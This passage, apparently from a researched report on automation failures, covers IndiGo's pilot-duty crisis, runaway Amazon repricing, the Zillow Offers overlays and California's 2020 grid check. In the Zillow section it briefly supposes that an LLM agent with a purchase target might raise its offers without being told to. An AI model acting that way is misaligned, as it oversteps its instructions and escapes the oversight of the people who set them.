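The minister told parliament that IndiGo had assured the government of full compliance and that "internal rostering disruptions" then led to the cancellations. According to DW, other airlines under the same rules reported no similar problems. But the comparison is limited, because those airlines had smaller networks or larger buffers and IndiGo's rosters depended heavily on night flying, according to Outlook Business. Staffing and rostering are also overlapping explanations, since the number of pilots an airline needs depends on how its roster distributes night work. IndiGo seems to have had too few pilots for the schedule it had promised and the rosters it was using.

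The evidence for a software fault is weak. The committee mentions deficiencies in software support, but press accounts of its findings name no product and describe no malfunction. The technical problems IndiGo cited included check-in, which is unrelated to rosters. If somebody had run an optimizer with the correct limits on the winter schedule, it could have revealed the shortage months ahead, though somebody would still have had to act on the result. "Over-optimisation" therefore seems to describe what managers wanted at least as much as what any program did.

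The most serious allegation is that IndiGo let the disruption happen to get the rules relaxed. Sam Thomas, president of the Airline Pilots' Association of India, accused airlines, and IndiGo in particular, of "deliberate operational slowdowns" whenever they disliked a new rule. Some circumstantial evidence supports the allegation. The regulator had already let its 2024 deadline slip, and in December IndiGo asked for relief from two specific clauses and got it. But the committee reportedly found poor planning and didn't mention intent. The disruption was also expensive for IndiGo, which had paid more than ₹7.5 billion in refunds by the time the minister spoke and whose shares fell about 9% in a week. No public evidence settles the question, but a milder version of the allegation is more plausible. After repeated delays, managers may have expected another and put off hiring.

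### Recovery by suspending the rule

On 5 December the regulator exempted IndiGo from the two clauses until 10 February 2026. Night again ended at 05:00, and the limit of two night landings no longer applied, according to Central Chronicle's *DGCA grants IndiGo relaxation in night-duty rules for pilots*. National Herald's *DGCA temporarily eases FDTL rules to help IndiGo recover* reports that pilots could again make up to six night landings and that the regulator also lifted the limit on consecutive nights. However, a junior minister later named only the clauses on the definition of night and on night landings (Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude*). The regulator separately dropped a weekly-rest provision from the revised rules, South First reported.

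Within days IndiGo was back to more than 1,800 flights a day. The exemption let existing pilots cover more night flights, but IndiGo had also just reset its network, and it cut its schedule from 8 December. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each change contributed to the recovery.

The regulator said the exemption "in no way amounts to dilution of safety requirements" and promised a review every 15 days (Rediff's *DGCA provides exemptions to crisis-hit IndiGo* (2025)). That claim is hard to reconcile with its own rule. The draft defines the hours from 02:00 to 06:00 as the period when alertness is lowest. The exemption stopped counting one of those hours as night, and it let tired crews make more landings while the whole operation was under strain. Thomas complained that in India "passenger convenience takes precedence over passenger safety". The minister nevertheless assured parliament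 that the safety reforms "remain fully in force".

In the regulator's defence, every Indian airline had worked with the old night limits until the end of October, so the exemption restored a risk that the authorities had accepted five weeks earlier. In July 2026, IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, asked for a permanent review of the rules, arguing that they make Indian airlines uncompetitive and that it would be unfair to call American duty rules less safe. The pilots' association replied that the current limits are a safety floor (Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules*). Without fatigue data from the exemption period, neither side can show how much risk the exemption added.

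In January the regulator fined IndiGo ₹204 million for failing to comply with the revised duty rules for 68 days, from 5 December to 10 February. The exemption covered the same dates, and more than three weeks of it remained when the fine was issued. The fine comes to ₹3 million a day, or about ₹1,700 (less than $20) for each of 1,800 daily flights. In an optimizer's terms, a hard constraint had become a soft one with a small penalty. An airline that expects such treatment has less reason to pay for spare pilots.

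### Penalties and inquiries up to late 2026

One-off fines of ₹18 million brought the total to ₹222 million, or about $2.45 million. The regulator cautioned the chief executive, Pieter Elbers, warned the chief operating officer and had the head of the operations control centre removed from that job. IndiGo also had to pledge a bank guarantee of ₹500 million, which the regulator releases in stages as it verifies reforms. Infrastructure Today's *DGCA Fines IndiGo ₹222 Million, Warns Management Over December Flight Disruptions* reports that ₹150 million of the guarantee is tied to staffing, rosters and fatigue management. The release of other parts depends on better digital systems and closer board supervision.

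The ministry ordered an internal inquiry into the shortcomings of the regulator, which had approved the larger winter schedule. A parliamentary panel found the replies of both the regulator and IndiGo "evasive", according to The Wire (2026).

The exemptions ended on schedule (News On AIR's *DGCA says temporary FDTL exemptions granted to IndiGo concludes* (2026)). IndiGo's figures for that date imply a margin of 5% for captains and 9% for first officers. *DGCA Exemption for IndiGo on 'Pilot Rest Periods' Ends Today* (Singh, 2026) cites a report that the crew buffer had risen from zero in December to only 3%, though that report may define the buffer differently. Elbers has since left, and IndiGo has appointed Willie Walsh, the former head of the airline association IATA, to succeed him (The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026)).

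India's competition authority opened an investigation in February 2026, on the grounds that IndiGo had created an artificial scarcity by cancelling many flights. IndiGo called the disruption an isolated event and offered commitments that include a crisis group, free rebooking and a limit on fares (Prokerala's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026)). The commitments would apply when IndiGo loses more than 30% of a day's planned capacity, excluding cancellations from causes beyond its control, such as weather, technical failures or regulatory restrictions. IndiGo blamed the December crisis partly on such causes, so it might argue that the commitments don't cover a repeat. The authority had not decided on the offer by 19 August, according to Business Standard's *CCI revises commitment rules as Google, IndiGo proposals await decision* (2026).

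The duty rules are still not fully in force. In October 2026 the regulator said it would allow no easing from March 2027 (Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026)). About a week later, *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (Sam, 2026) reported that the regulator had moved the deadline for full implementation to 31 March 2027, the third extension, after airlines cited costs and crew requirements. The Federation of Indian Pilots had asked the minister to assess each airline's staffing before approving any further relaxation (Free Press Journal's *Pilots' Body Opposes DGCA Flight Duty Norms Extension Till March*).

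## Amazon booksellers, 2011: two pricing rules drove each other to $23.7 million

Southwest and IndiGo each had managers with authority over the whole operation. On Amazon's marketplace, independent sellers offer the same product, and each controls only its own price. In April 2011, two booksellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of the same biology book. Their prices rose every day until one reached $23,698,655.93.

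The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a standard 1992 work on developmental biology that had gone out of print. A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, found the listings while looking for a spare copy. Fifteen used copies were available from $35.54. Most of what is known comes from Eisen's account, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, because he kept reloading the page and writing down the prices.

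### How Eisen worked out the rules

On the first day the seller profnath asked $1,730,045.91 and another, bordeebook, asked $2,198,177.95, according to nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million and within $5,000 of each other. By that evening bordeebook's had risen again, to $3,536,675.57. Eisen noticed that this was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as on the first day. As he kept watching, he saw that profnath's price changed once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and that some hours later bordeebook's changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

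Profnath's rule makes sense for a seller who has a copy and wants to be only just the cheapest, asking $9.98, for example, when a rival asks $10.00. Always charging 27% more than a visible competitor, as bordeebook did, is harder to explain. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so some buyers might pay extra for its reliability, and it could then buy profnath's copy and send it on. At ordinary prices, say $106.23 and $134.97, that would leave $28.74 to cover fees, postage and profit. The rule could also make sense for a seller with a copy in stock, if buyers would pay more because of its reputation.

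The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed the problem, and bordeebook's price followed to $134.97. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* reports that the price was back up to $237.19 on 23 April. Under the old rules, bordeebook's price would have reached about $349 by then, and neither reset price would have led to $237.19 after any whole number of rounds. So at least one seller had probably changed its rule as well as its price.

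### The arithmetic of the loop

In each round, bordeebook's price is multiplied by both factors:

> new price = 0.9983 × 1.270589 × old price ≈ 1.2684 × old price

After n rounds the price is 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value, so it doubles about every three days. Eisen's figures fit this closely. Ten rounds from bordeebook's first recorded price give $23,698,697, which is $41 more than the actual peak, and rounding in the two factors can explain the difference.

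Nobody recorded where the climb began. If it began at $134.97, the price to which bordeebook later returned, the number of rounds was:

> ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.08 / 0.238 ≈ 51

At one round a day, the loop would have started in late February. After ten days the price would have been about $1,455, which might not look absurd for a scarce scientific book. It would have passed $1 million after 38 days and peaked 13 days later.

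Prices climb without limit if the product of the two factors is above 1, fall to whatever floor exists if it is below 1, and stay where they are if it is exactly 1. The other pairs of factors in this table are invented.

| Seller A's factor | Seller B's factor | Product | A $100 price after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | 1.2684 | $14.6 million |
| 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.0094 | $160 |
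| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 | $100 |
| 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.9898 | $60 |

Speed matters too. With a round every 15 minutes, the 51 rounds would have taken less than 13 hours.

Rules that add a fixed amount can also keep pushing prices up, though more slowly. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) shows the settings of one tool that lets a seller charge €5 more than its cheapest competitor. If that competitor always undercuts by one cent, both prices rise by €4.99 a round.

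A small change to bordeebook's rule would have made the loop harmless. Dana Popescu, who studied such rules at the business school INSEAD, describes a sensible one for a seller with the better reputation in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce*. The seller starts from the lowest price it would accept and adds a percentage of the competitor's price. Suppose bordeebook had charged $30 plus half of profnath's price. The combined rule would then be:

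> new price = 30 + 0.5 × 0.9983 × old price

Each round roughly halves the distance to $59.90, where the price settles even if it starts at a million dollars.

A third new copy at a fixed price would probably also have stopped the climb, if both rules tracked the cheapest competitor. The loop depended on only two new copies being for sale and nobody watching either price.

### Why ordinary tests would have missed it

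Neither seller's software malfunctioned. Given a competitor's price of $10.00, profnath's tool would have returned $9.98 and Bordeebook's would have returned $12.71, both as intended. Testing either tool alone with a fixed price would not have revealed the problem, because it arose only when the two tools reacted to each other's prices. The AI Incident Database files the case under "Amazon Algorithmic Pricing", although Amazon set neither price.

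Simulating a competitor that reacts would be a better test, but the result depends on which competitor the tester chooses. Bordeebook's rule, run against a copy of itself, multiplies the price by 1.61 every round, so the problem is obvious within a few rounds. Profnath's rule, run against its own copy, lowers the price by a third of one per cent a round, which a short test could easily miss. Neither seller could have tested against the other's rule without knowing what it was. A reviewer could still have noticed, without running a test, that both tools lacked a maximum price.

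### Goods for a penny, December 2014

A runaway price does more damage when it falls than when it rises, because buyers arrive at once when a price is too low. No sale of the fly book at these prices is known, so the climb probably cost the two sellers little.

RepricerExpress, a pricing tool made by a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, caused such a fall on Friday 12 December 2014. Between 7 and 8 pm, its customers' goods appeared on Amazon's UK site for as little as one penny, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut* reports that sellers in the United States also complained of losses. The company stopped sending wrong prices after about an hour but didn't restore most of the old ones until early Saturday.

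Nobody has published an audited total of the losses. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* said they might reach hundreds of thousands of pounds, and quoted the owner of a baby-clothes shop who put her own loss at about £20,000. The games retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers paid £146.59. One seller quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours.

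A competitor of RepricerExpress gave the largest estimate of the scale, up to 75 million items, in Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014). It estimated that around 2,000 sellers were affected. The 75 million figure is doubtful because RepricerExpress advertised a speed of 60,000 listings an hour, and it is possible only if that speed applied to each customer separately.

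Amazon cancelled most of the orders. Sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses were worst affected, because Amazon could ship the goods before the sellers could check the orders. RepricerExpress had said that Amazon would compensate businesses, but Amazon refused, according to Derry Daily's *Derry Company in More Trouble over 1p Amazon Pricing Error* (2014). Amazon told sellers to take the matter up with the software company.

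The cause is uncertain. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the error to a "self-reinforcing loop", and Popescu also describes the case as runaway undercutting. But RepricerExpress said only that a problem had caused it to send incorrect prices and that it was investigating. A loop of one-penny cuts would need 999 steps to bring a £10 item down to a penny, which means one cut every 3.6 seconds for an hour. Percentage cuts could do it faster, but any loop should have stopped at the sellers' minimum prices. A plain software fault therefore seems more likely, which would make this case different from the booksellers'.

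Another tool, Informed Repricer, caused a better-documented fall in prices in April 2018, and Pingoru's *Informed Repricer incident* (2018) preserves the post-mortem. The tool was supposed to cut a seller's price until the seller won the "Buy Box", the part of an Amazon page with the main purchase button. A small change meant to improve performance left the seller's identity blank, so the tool could not detect when its customer had won and kept cutting. Engineers first suspected a customer setting and issued two patches that did not help. They found the cause four days after the first complaint. The fault affected about 200 users, but their prices stopped at the minimums they had set.

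### What floors and ceilings can and can't do

Starting from $134.97, the climb would have ended within about a week if either seller had set a maximum price of $500 for the fly book. If profnath had set that limit, bordeebook's price could not have exceeded $635. Calzolari and Hanspach, who surveyed 185 repricing tools, mention minimum and maximum prices among the standard inputs.

RepricerExpress was also meant never to go below a seller's minimum price, but Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* reports that "somehow, this safeguard was ignored". The limit was part of the software that failed. Informed Repricer checked minimum and maximum prices as the last step before sending a price to Amazon, and the earlier error did not affect that check.

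A limit that Amazon enforces is even more independent. Days before the penny sales, Amazon had told UK sellers that from 14 January 2015 they could no longer opt out of all its checks for pricing errors. RepricerExpress' *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors* explains that sellers can give Amazon a minimum and maximum price for each product. Otherwise, Amazon applies undisclosed limits based on past prices and deactivates any listing outside them.

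But independent limits can conflict. Aura, another maker of pricing software, warns that its tool can't read the limits a seller has stored with Amazon. If Amazon's minimum is higher than the tool's, the tool may send a price that triggers an error. Aura therefore recommends not storing limits with Amazon, which avoids these errors but removes a second check that would still work if the tool failed. Amazon's own limits can also be wrong. In the seller forum thread *Potential pricing errors offer deactivation notification in Pricing Health*, a bookseller complained that Amazon deactivated a listing priced at £104, the recommended retail price, while selling the same book at that price itself.

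Someone also has to set the price limits, and a large seller may have hundreds of thousands of products. Repricer's *Why Your Amazon Repricing Keeps Lowering Your Price to the Bottom*, a vendor's guide last checked in August 2026, describes new products that end up with no minimum at all. It also describes a seller who enters a minimum of $14 because it feels safe, when the break-even price is $15.50. Two undercutting tools can push the price down to that minimum within minutes, and the seller then loses $1.50 on every sale even though the software is working as configured.

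Even a correct price floor becomes wrong when costs change. In January 2026 Amazon raised its warehouse and delivery fees by an average of $0.08 per item, and by $0.51 for small items priced above $50. Any minimum a seller had typed in earlier was then too low by the amount of the increase. Repricer sells a feature that calculates the floor from costs, which helps only if the seller keeps the cost data up to date.

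Limits also don't prevent prices that are stable but too high. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, found that sellers who adopted repricing tools initially cut their prices by about 17%. To escape the resulting price wars, some tools offer "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, such a rule eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. These price cycles were fairly rare in the data. They don't require software that learns to keep prices high, which is a separate problem that comes up again with LLM agents.

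An increase of 11.4% takes a $20 item to $22.28. Few sellers would set a maximum price that low, because it would also block ordinary increases, and a seller who profits from the higher price has no reason to. Amazon's default limits are also unlikely to help, because they are based on past prices and will probably rise if prices stay high for long enough.

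## Zillow Offers, 2021: a home-buying algorithm and the people who adjusted it

Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, also bought houses itself and used software to set the prices it paid. The booksellers could correct an absurd price before anybody paid it, but Zillow could wait months for a resale to show whether a price had been right. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers. Zillow Group (2021) wrote off about $304 million on homes it had bought in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, presumably because many were already under contract. About a quarter of the staff lost their jobs in the closure, or 2,000 people according to Fortune (2022).

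Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). By the start of November it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

### How Zillow made an offer

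Zillow Offers started with the Zestimate, Zillow's automatic valuation of more than 100 million American homes. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder lawsuit, describes the steps. A homeowner who liked the Zestimate asked for an offer. Zillow sent a pricing expert, who adjusted the figure, and computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. If the owner accepted the offer, Zillow bought the home, made repairs and put it on the market. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets, without the expert.

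Zillow meant to earn money from transaction fees. Jeremy Wacksman, then chief operating officer, told investors the company wanted to stay within 2% of break-even on its homes. But it owned each home for a while, so the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead, as Barton said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2021).

The business also depended on volume. When Barton returned as chief executive in 2019, he set a target of 5,000 homes a month within five years. Zillow's homes division lost $118 million before tax in the first half of 2021, even though the company earned almost 6% on the homes it sold in the second quarter. Overheads presumably account for much of the difference, and more sales would have spread them across more homes. The business had made a profit in only one quarter, early in the pandemic, according to Online Marketplaces' *A "Tough Day" at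 Zillow as Rich Barton Drops iBuying Bombshell*.

### When a rising market slows

A price forecast has to assume how long the current trend will last. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and prices have been rising by 1.5% a month. The model forecasts the same growth rate for the coming months, but growth falls to 0.3% a month just after the purchase.

| Months until resale | Forecast price | Actual price | Error |
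|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $418,300 | $403,600 | $14,700 |
| 6 | $437,400 | $407,300 | $30,100 |

Prices never fall in this example, yet the company loses money if it has paid in advance for growth that doesn't come. A 2% margin on such a home is only $8,000. Errors about individual homes, such as overlooking a crack in a wall, partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but an error about the market shifts all the forecasts in the same direction.

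The American housing market slowed in 2021. Bank of America figures reported in Fortune (2021) show that the number of homes sold for between $250,000 and $500,000, apparently Zillow's main range, was 48% higher in May than a year earlier. By the autumn, annual growth was about 3%. This is only indirect evidence that Zillow's price forecasts were too high, because the figures measure sales rather than prices and the pandemic had probably depressed sales in May 2020.

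Renovation delays made any such error more expensive. In the example, each extra month of ownership adds about $5,000 to the error. Zillow blamed a labour shortage when it paused new offers in October, and in its results it attributed the division's disappointing revenue mainly to limited capacity for renovation and resale.

### Why sellers accept the wrong offers

A home-buying model can lose money even when the market is steady and its errors average zero. Suppose 100 homes are worth $400,000 each, and the company offers $420,000 for half of them and $380,000 for the rest. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers, so the company buys 50 homes and loses $20,000 on each. The low offers never lead to a purchase, so they can't offset these losses, a problem economists call adverse selection.

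The company can try to correct for this by moving all its offers up or down:

| Change to every offer | Offers | Homes bought | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 lower | $400,000 and $360,000 | 50 | $0 | $0 |
| None | $420,000 and $380,000 | 50 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| $24,000 higher | $444,000 and $404,000 | 100 | $24,000 | $2.4 million |

Raising every offer by $24,000, or 6% of a home's value, doubles the number of purchases. The company loses only $4,000 on each of the 50 additional homes, but it also pays $24,000 more for each of the 50 homes it would have bought anyway, so the increase lowers its profit by $28,000 per additional home. A manager who watches only the number of purchases will think the change succeeded.

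Real owners are less exacting, and some will accept less than the market price for a quick and certain sale, which is why such companies can exist. But owners know about defects that a model can't see, and they can ask an estate agent or a rival company for another price. A model that is accurate on homes in general will therefore be less accurate on the homes the company buys, and the company can learn how much less only from the offers that owners accept. Neither Zillow's results nor the court order measures this effect. Leaving the pricing expert out of the initial offer may have made it worse, if no later inspection caught the same problems. Adverse selection also applies to LLM agents that trade with people who are free to refuse, such as the shop-running agents that customers have talked into discounts.

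### Project Ketchup

The shareholders' complaint relies on press reports, purchase figures and the accounts of former employees. It alleges that Zillow's models underestimated how fast prices were rising in early 2021, so the company's offers were too low and it missed its purchase targets. Managers responded with "Project Ketchup", which added systematic "overlays" to the prices that the algorithm and the pricing analysts had suggested. From about June to August, the overlays allegedly raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% across all markets, and several former employees mentioned increases of up to $100,000 per home.

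Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays and 7,359 in the three quarters after they began. According to the complaint, Zillow tried to save money by cutting its renovation budgets and asking contractors to renovate more homes for less money. Contractors began to refuse the work, and unfinished homes piled up.

Zillow conceded in court that it did not rely solely on algorithms for its pricing and buying decisions, and that it had not explicitly told investors about Project Ketchup or the overlays. But it argued that it had disclosed enough by saying it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market", and that the overlays were no different from adjustments to the pricing models. It disputes the former employees' accounts and denies fraud.

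No court has found the allegations true. In December 2022 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed, but at that stage the judge had to assume the factual allegations were true and decide only whether they amounted to a plausible claim.

Zillow's argument that an overlay is just another adjustment is partly right, because adding 6% by hand produces the same offer as changing the model to offer 6% more. But people choose and check the two changes differently. Engineers can test a change to the model against past sales. If managers choose an overlay to reach a purchase target, a rise in purchases will seem to show that the overlay was right, whatever the homes later sell for.

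An overlay can also overcorrect if an upgrade to the algorithm fixes part of the same error. On 15 June, when the overlays were allegedly already in use, Zillow announced an upgrade that let the Zestimate react faster to market trends. If offers were 6% too low and an upgrade cut that error to 2%, a 6% overlay would leave them about 4% too high. It is unknown whether this happened at Zillow.

Employees almost certainly knew about the project, since the company allegedly gave out T-shirts and water bottles that looked like ketchup bottles. The people unaware of the override were mainly investors, who had heard about progress in pricing models and automation. In Texas, by contrast, regulators ordered a price override in public in February 2021. An LLM agent with a target of 5,000 homes a month might raise its offers without being told to, and there would be no company meeting where somebody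 could object.

The trial court let the shareholders sue as a class in August 2024, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025, according to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026). Zillow argued that it had claimed only "progress" on its models, and that press and analyst reports had already quantified its forecasting problems seven times. On 5 October 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026).

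On 28 October Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). Insurance will cover about $48 million. If a judge approves the settlement, the trial scheduled for September 2027 will not take place. That trial would deal mainly with what Zillow told its investors, and only indirectly with whether the overlays caused the losses.

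### Model, managers or business?

Zillow's forecasts seem to have been poor. If the former employees are right, the forecasts were too low in the spring, and Zillow said it paid too much in the summer. The November estimates proved too pessimistic. In February 2022 Barton said homes were selling faster and at better prices than Zillow had projected, as RISMedia reported, and Zillow Group announced smaller fourth-quarter inventory losses than it had expected. Errors in both directions within a year fit Barton's explanation, but he had set the purchase targets and had an obvious reason to blame the market.

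If the whole $304 million write-down relates to the 9,680 homes bought in the third quarter, the loss was about $31,400 per home. The alleged overlays of 4% to 8% would add $16,000 to $32,000 to the price of a $400,000 home, which is roughly half to all of that loss. Buying more homes also increased the total loss. At the earlier rate of 1,823 purchases a quarter, the same loss per home would have added up to $57 million. The June upgrade may explain part of the increase in purchases, so the overlays may not account for all of it.

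The overlays were not obviously reckless when they began. Zillow made 5.76% on the homes it sold in the second quarter, well above its target range, and Wacksman attributed a good part of this to rising prices. Raising offers by 4% to 8% would have brought the margin to between about +2% and −2%, almost exactly the range Zillow wanted, but only if prices kept rising as before. The extra margin had provided some slack, and the overlays used it up shortly before the market slowed.

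Zillow also concluded that the business was too risky at the size it needed. In a letter quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, it told shareholders that large scale would require too much equity capital and make earnings too volatile. A rough calculation supports this. A company that buys 5,000 homes a month and owns each for six months holds 30,000 homes, worth $12 billion at $400,000 each. A forecast 5% too high across the market would cost it $600 million, and Zillow had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. A better model would reduce such errors but still leave the company exposed to sudden changes in the market.

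Competition added to the pressure to grow. According to the shareholders' complaint, Barton acknowledged that Zillow was behind Opendoor and Offerpad, which had entered the business a few years earlier. The overlays probably made the 2021 losses much larger, but they resulted from a push to buy more homes. Zillow was pushing for volume because, by its own account, the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale.

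## California, August 2020: market software approved power exports the grid could not support

Zillow's prices went wrong partly because people overrode the software, but in California the software itself failed to catch a planning error. On the evening of 14 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States, the state's main grid operator ordered utilities to disconnect customers because supply was running short. It did so again the next evening. The last such order before these was in 2001.

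The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) manages the grid for about 80% of the state's demand. To plan each day, it runs a market that matches bids to buy and sell power, then checks whether the resulting plan is physically possible. For both evenings, these two stages had approved about 3,000 megawatts (MW) of exports to neighbouring grids, at least three times the amount CAISO then told the utilities to cut.

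The main accounts are *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), by the grid operator (CAISO), the state's utilities commission (CPUC) and its energy commission (CEC), and *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by CAISO's independent Department of Market Monitoring.

| | 14 August | 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency declared | 6:38 pm | 6:28 pm |
| Cut ordered | about 1,000 MW | about 500 MW |
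| Duration of the order | about an hour | about 20 minutes |
| Customers affected | 492,000 | 321,000 |
| Forecast demand left unscheduled the day before, 6 to 7 pm | 1,527 MW | 2,866 MW |
| Exports curtailed | about 90 MW | about 30 MW |

Some customers lost power for up to two and a half hours because the utilities carried out the cuts and may have disconnected more than CAISO asked. The second emergency ended when wind output rose by more than 500 MW, according to the *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020) from FERC, the federal energy regulator.

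CAISO still had some power when it cut customers off. It ordered the cuts to protect its reserves, which reliability standards require it to hold at about 6% of demand in case a large plant fails. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, found in its *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* (2021) that some operators were unsure whether they could use these reserves for an ordinary shortage during an emergency. The limit therefore depended on how people interpreted it, as did IndiGo's rule on consecutive nights.

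### A market and a check

In the first stage, generators offer power, utilities bid for what they expect their customers to use, and traders bid for power to export from the area. Any bidder, including an exporter, can name a price or "self-schedule", which means accepting whatever price the market sets.

Traders can also place virtual bids, which are financial positions with no power plant or customer behind them. A trader who sells 5 MW virtually receives the day-ahead price and later pays the real-time price for the same amount, so the trade makes money if the real-time price is lower. Such trades normally bring the two prices closer together. But the first stage counts a virtual sale as supply, even though it will never produce electricity.

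The second stage, called residual unit commitment, is supposed to correct for this. It removes the virtual bids, replaces the utilities' bids with CAISO's own demand forecast, and uses forecasts of wind and solar output. If the plan is short of supply, the software can commit more plants. If none are left, it should cut exports, starting with those not backed by a specific plant.

Suppose physical supply and forecast demand are both 100 units. Utilities bid to buy only 94, traders want to export 10, and other traders sell 5 units of virtual supply. No power plant is dedicated to supplying the exports.

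| | Market | Physical check |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 100 real + 5 virtual = 105 | 100 |
| Demand at home | 94 bid | 100 forecast |
| Exports | 10 | 10 |
| Result | 1 to spare | 10 short |

The market approves all the exports because it has to serve only 104 units from an apparent supply of 105. It would have approved 5 units of exports if the utilities had bid for the full 100, or 6 if there had been no virtual supply. It would have rejected all the exports only if neither error had occurred. A working check rejects them in every case, because it uses neither the utilities' bids nor the virtual ones.

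### How a pricing change disabled the check

CAISO's software solves the second stage twice. A "scheduling run" uses a list of priorities to determine what to cut when supply is short. A "pricing run" then calculates prices that fit the scheduling results and the $1,000 cap on bids. In 2014 CAISO began taking the schedules from the pricing run too, because schedules and prices had sometimes been inconsistent.

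CAISO applied this change to all its markets, including the physical check. CAISO, CPUC and CEC later concluded that the change was never necessary for the check, which doesn't produce energy schedules that have to match a price. When CAISO's staff reviewed the results for 14 and 15 August, they found that the scheduling run had reduced the unsupported exports. But CAISO had used the results of the pricing run, which kept those exports and relaxed the requirement that supply equal demand.

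Different penalties can lead two runs of the same problem to different results. Suppose the scheduling run applies a penalty of $1,200 for each megawatt-hour of exports it cuts and $1,500 for each megawatt-hour of demand it leaves unserved. Cutting exports is cheaper, so the software does that first. If the pricing run caps both penalties at $1,000, cutting exports is no longer cheaper, and the software no longer puts it first. These figures are invented, but CAISO's pricing run presumably lost the order of priorities in a similar way.

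When there is enough power, neither run has to cut anything, so both can approve the same exports. The fault would not have shown up even in years of ordinary days.

### From low priority to high priority

In the day-ahead market, exports not backed by a specific power plant ranked below self-scheduled Californian demand, but once the market had approved them, the real-time software automatically ranked them above demand in California. According to CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, close to 3,000 MW of exports with no capacity contract had this higher priority in each hour with outages. CAISO's tariff and manuals ranked such exports below Californian demand in real time, and the department had understood the rules that way.

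The exports' high priority also removed a possible warning. CAISO also runs its real-time market for upcoming periods. If those advance runs had cut exports, operators could have discussed the shortage earlier with their counterparts on neighbouring grids.

Operators could still cut exports by hand, but they rarely do. CAISO, CPUC and CEC give several reasons:

- Operators need to know which exports have priority, and that information has to be readily available.
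- The grid that expects the power needs time to find a replacement, or it may face an emergency of its own.
- An export can make room on a power line for an import in the other direction, so cancelling one can mean losing the other.
- Neighbours may refuse emergency help to an operator that has just cut off their supply.

These are good reasons to decide a day ahead which exports the grid can support, while everyone still has time to change plans. But the day-ahead stage approved exports it should have rejected, and the real-time software treated that approval as a commitment.

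### When a check inherits the error

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails when the first stage has already failed:

> chance that a bad plan gets through = chance that the market approves it × chance that the check then misses it

Suppose the market approves impossible exports on ten days a year. A check that misses one bad plan in ten would let one through each year. A check that works only when supply is ample would let through all ten, but it would still be right on the other 355 days, or 97% of the time. A high average success rate can therefore hide the fact that a check never catches a bad plan.

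CAISO's check used independent data, since it ignored the bids that had distorted the market's results, but its method still included a pricing feature designed for the markets. Testing the check would have required simulating a shortage with more exports than the grid could support. The same problem can arise when one LLM agent checks another's work, especially if both run on the same model or read the same stale record.

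A check can also be wrong because its inputs are wrong. Demand on 14 August peaked about 1,000 MW above CAISO's day-ahead forecast, so even a working check would have compared the plan with a figure that was too low. WECC reported that forecasts across the western grid were too low on both days and that pandemic-related gaps in weather data probably contributed. Some operators' temperature forecasts were up to 9°F too low, and one operator estimated that each degree changed its demand by 120 to 200 MW.

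### How much the software fault mattered

The three agencies found no single cause. They listed extreme heat and inadequate planning targets ahead of the market's faults, and confirmed all three factors in their final analysis (CPUC, 2021). CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring also considered the capacity planning rules the most significant factor that officials could act on.

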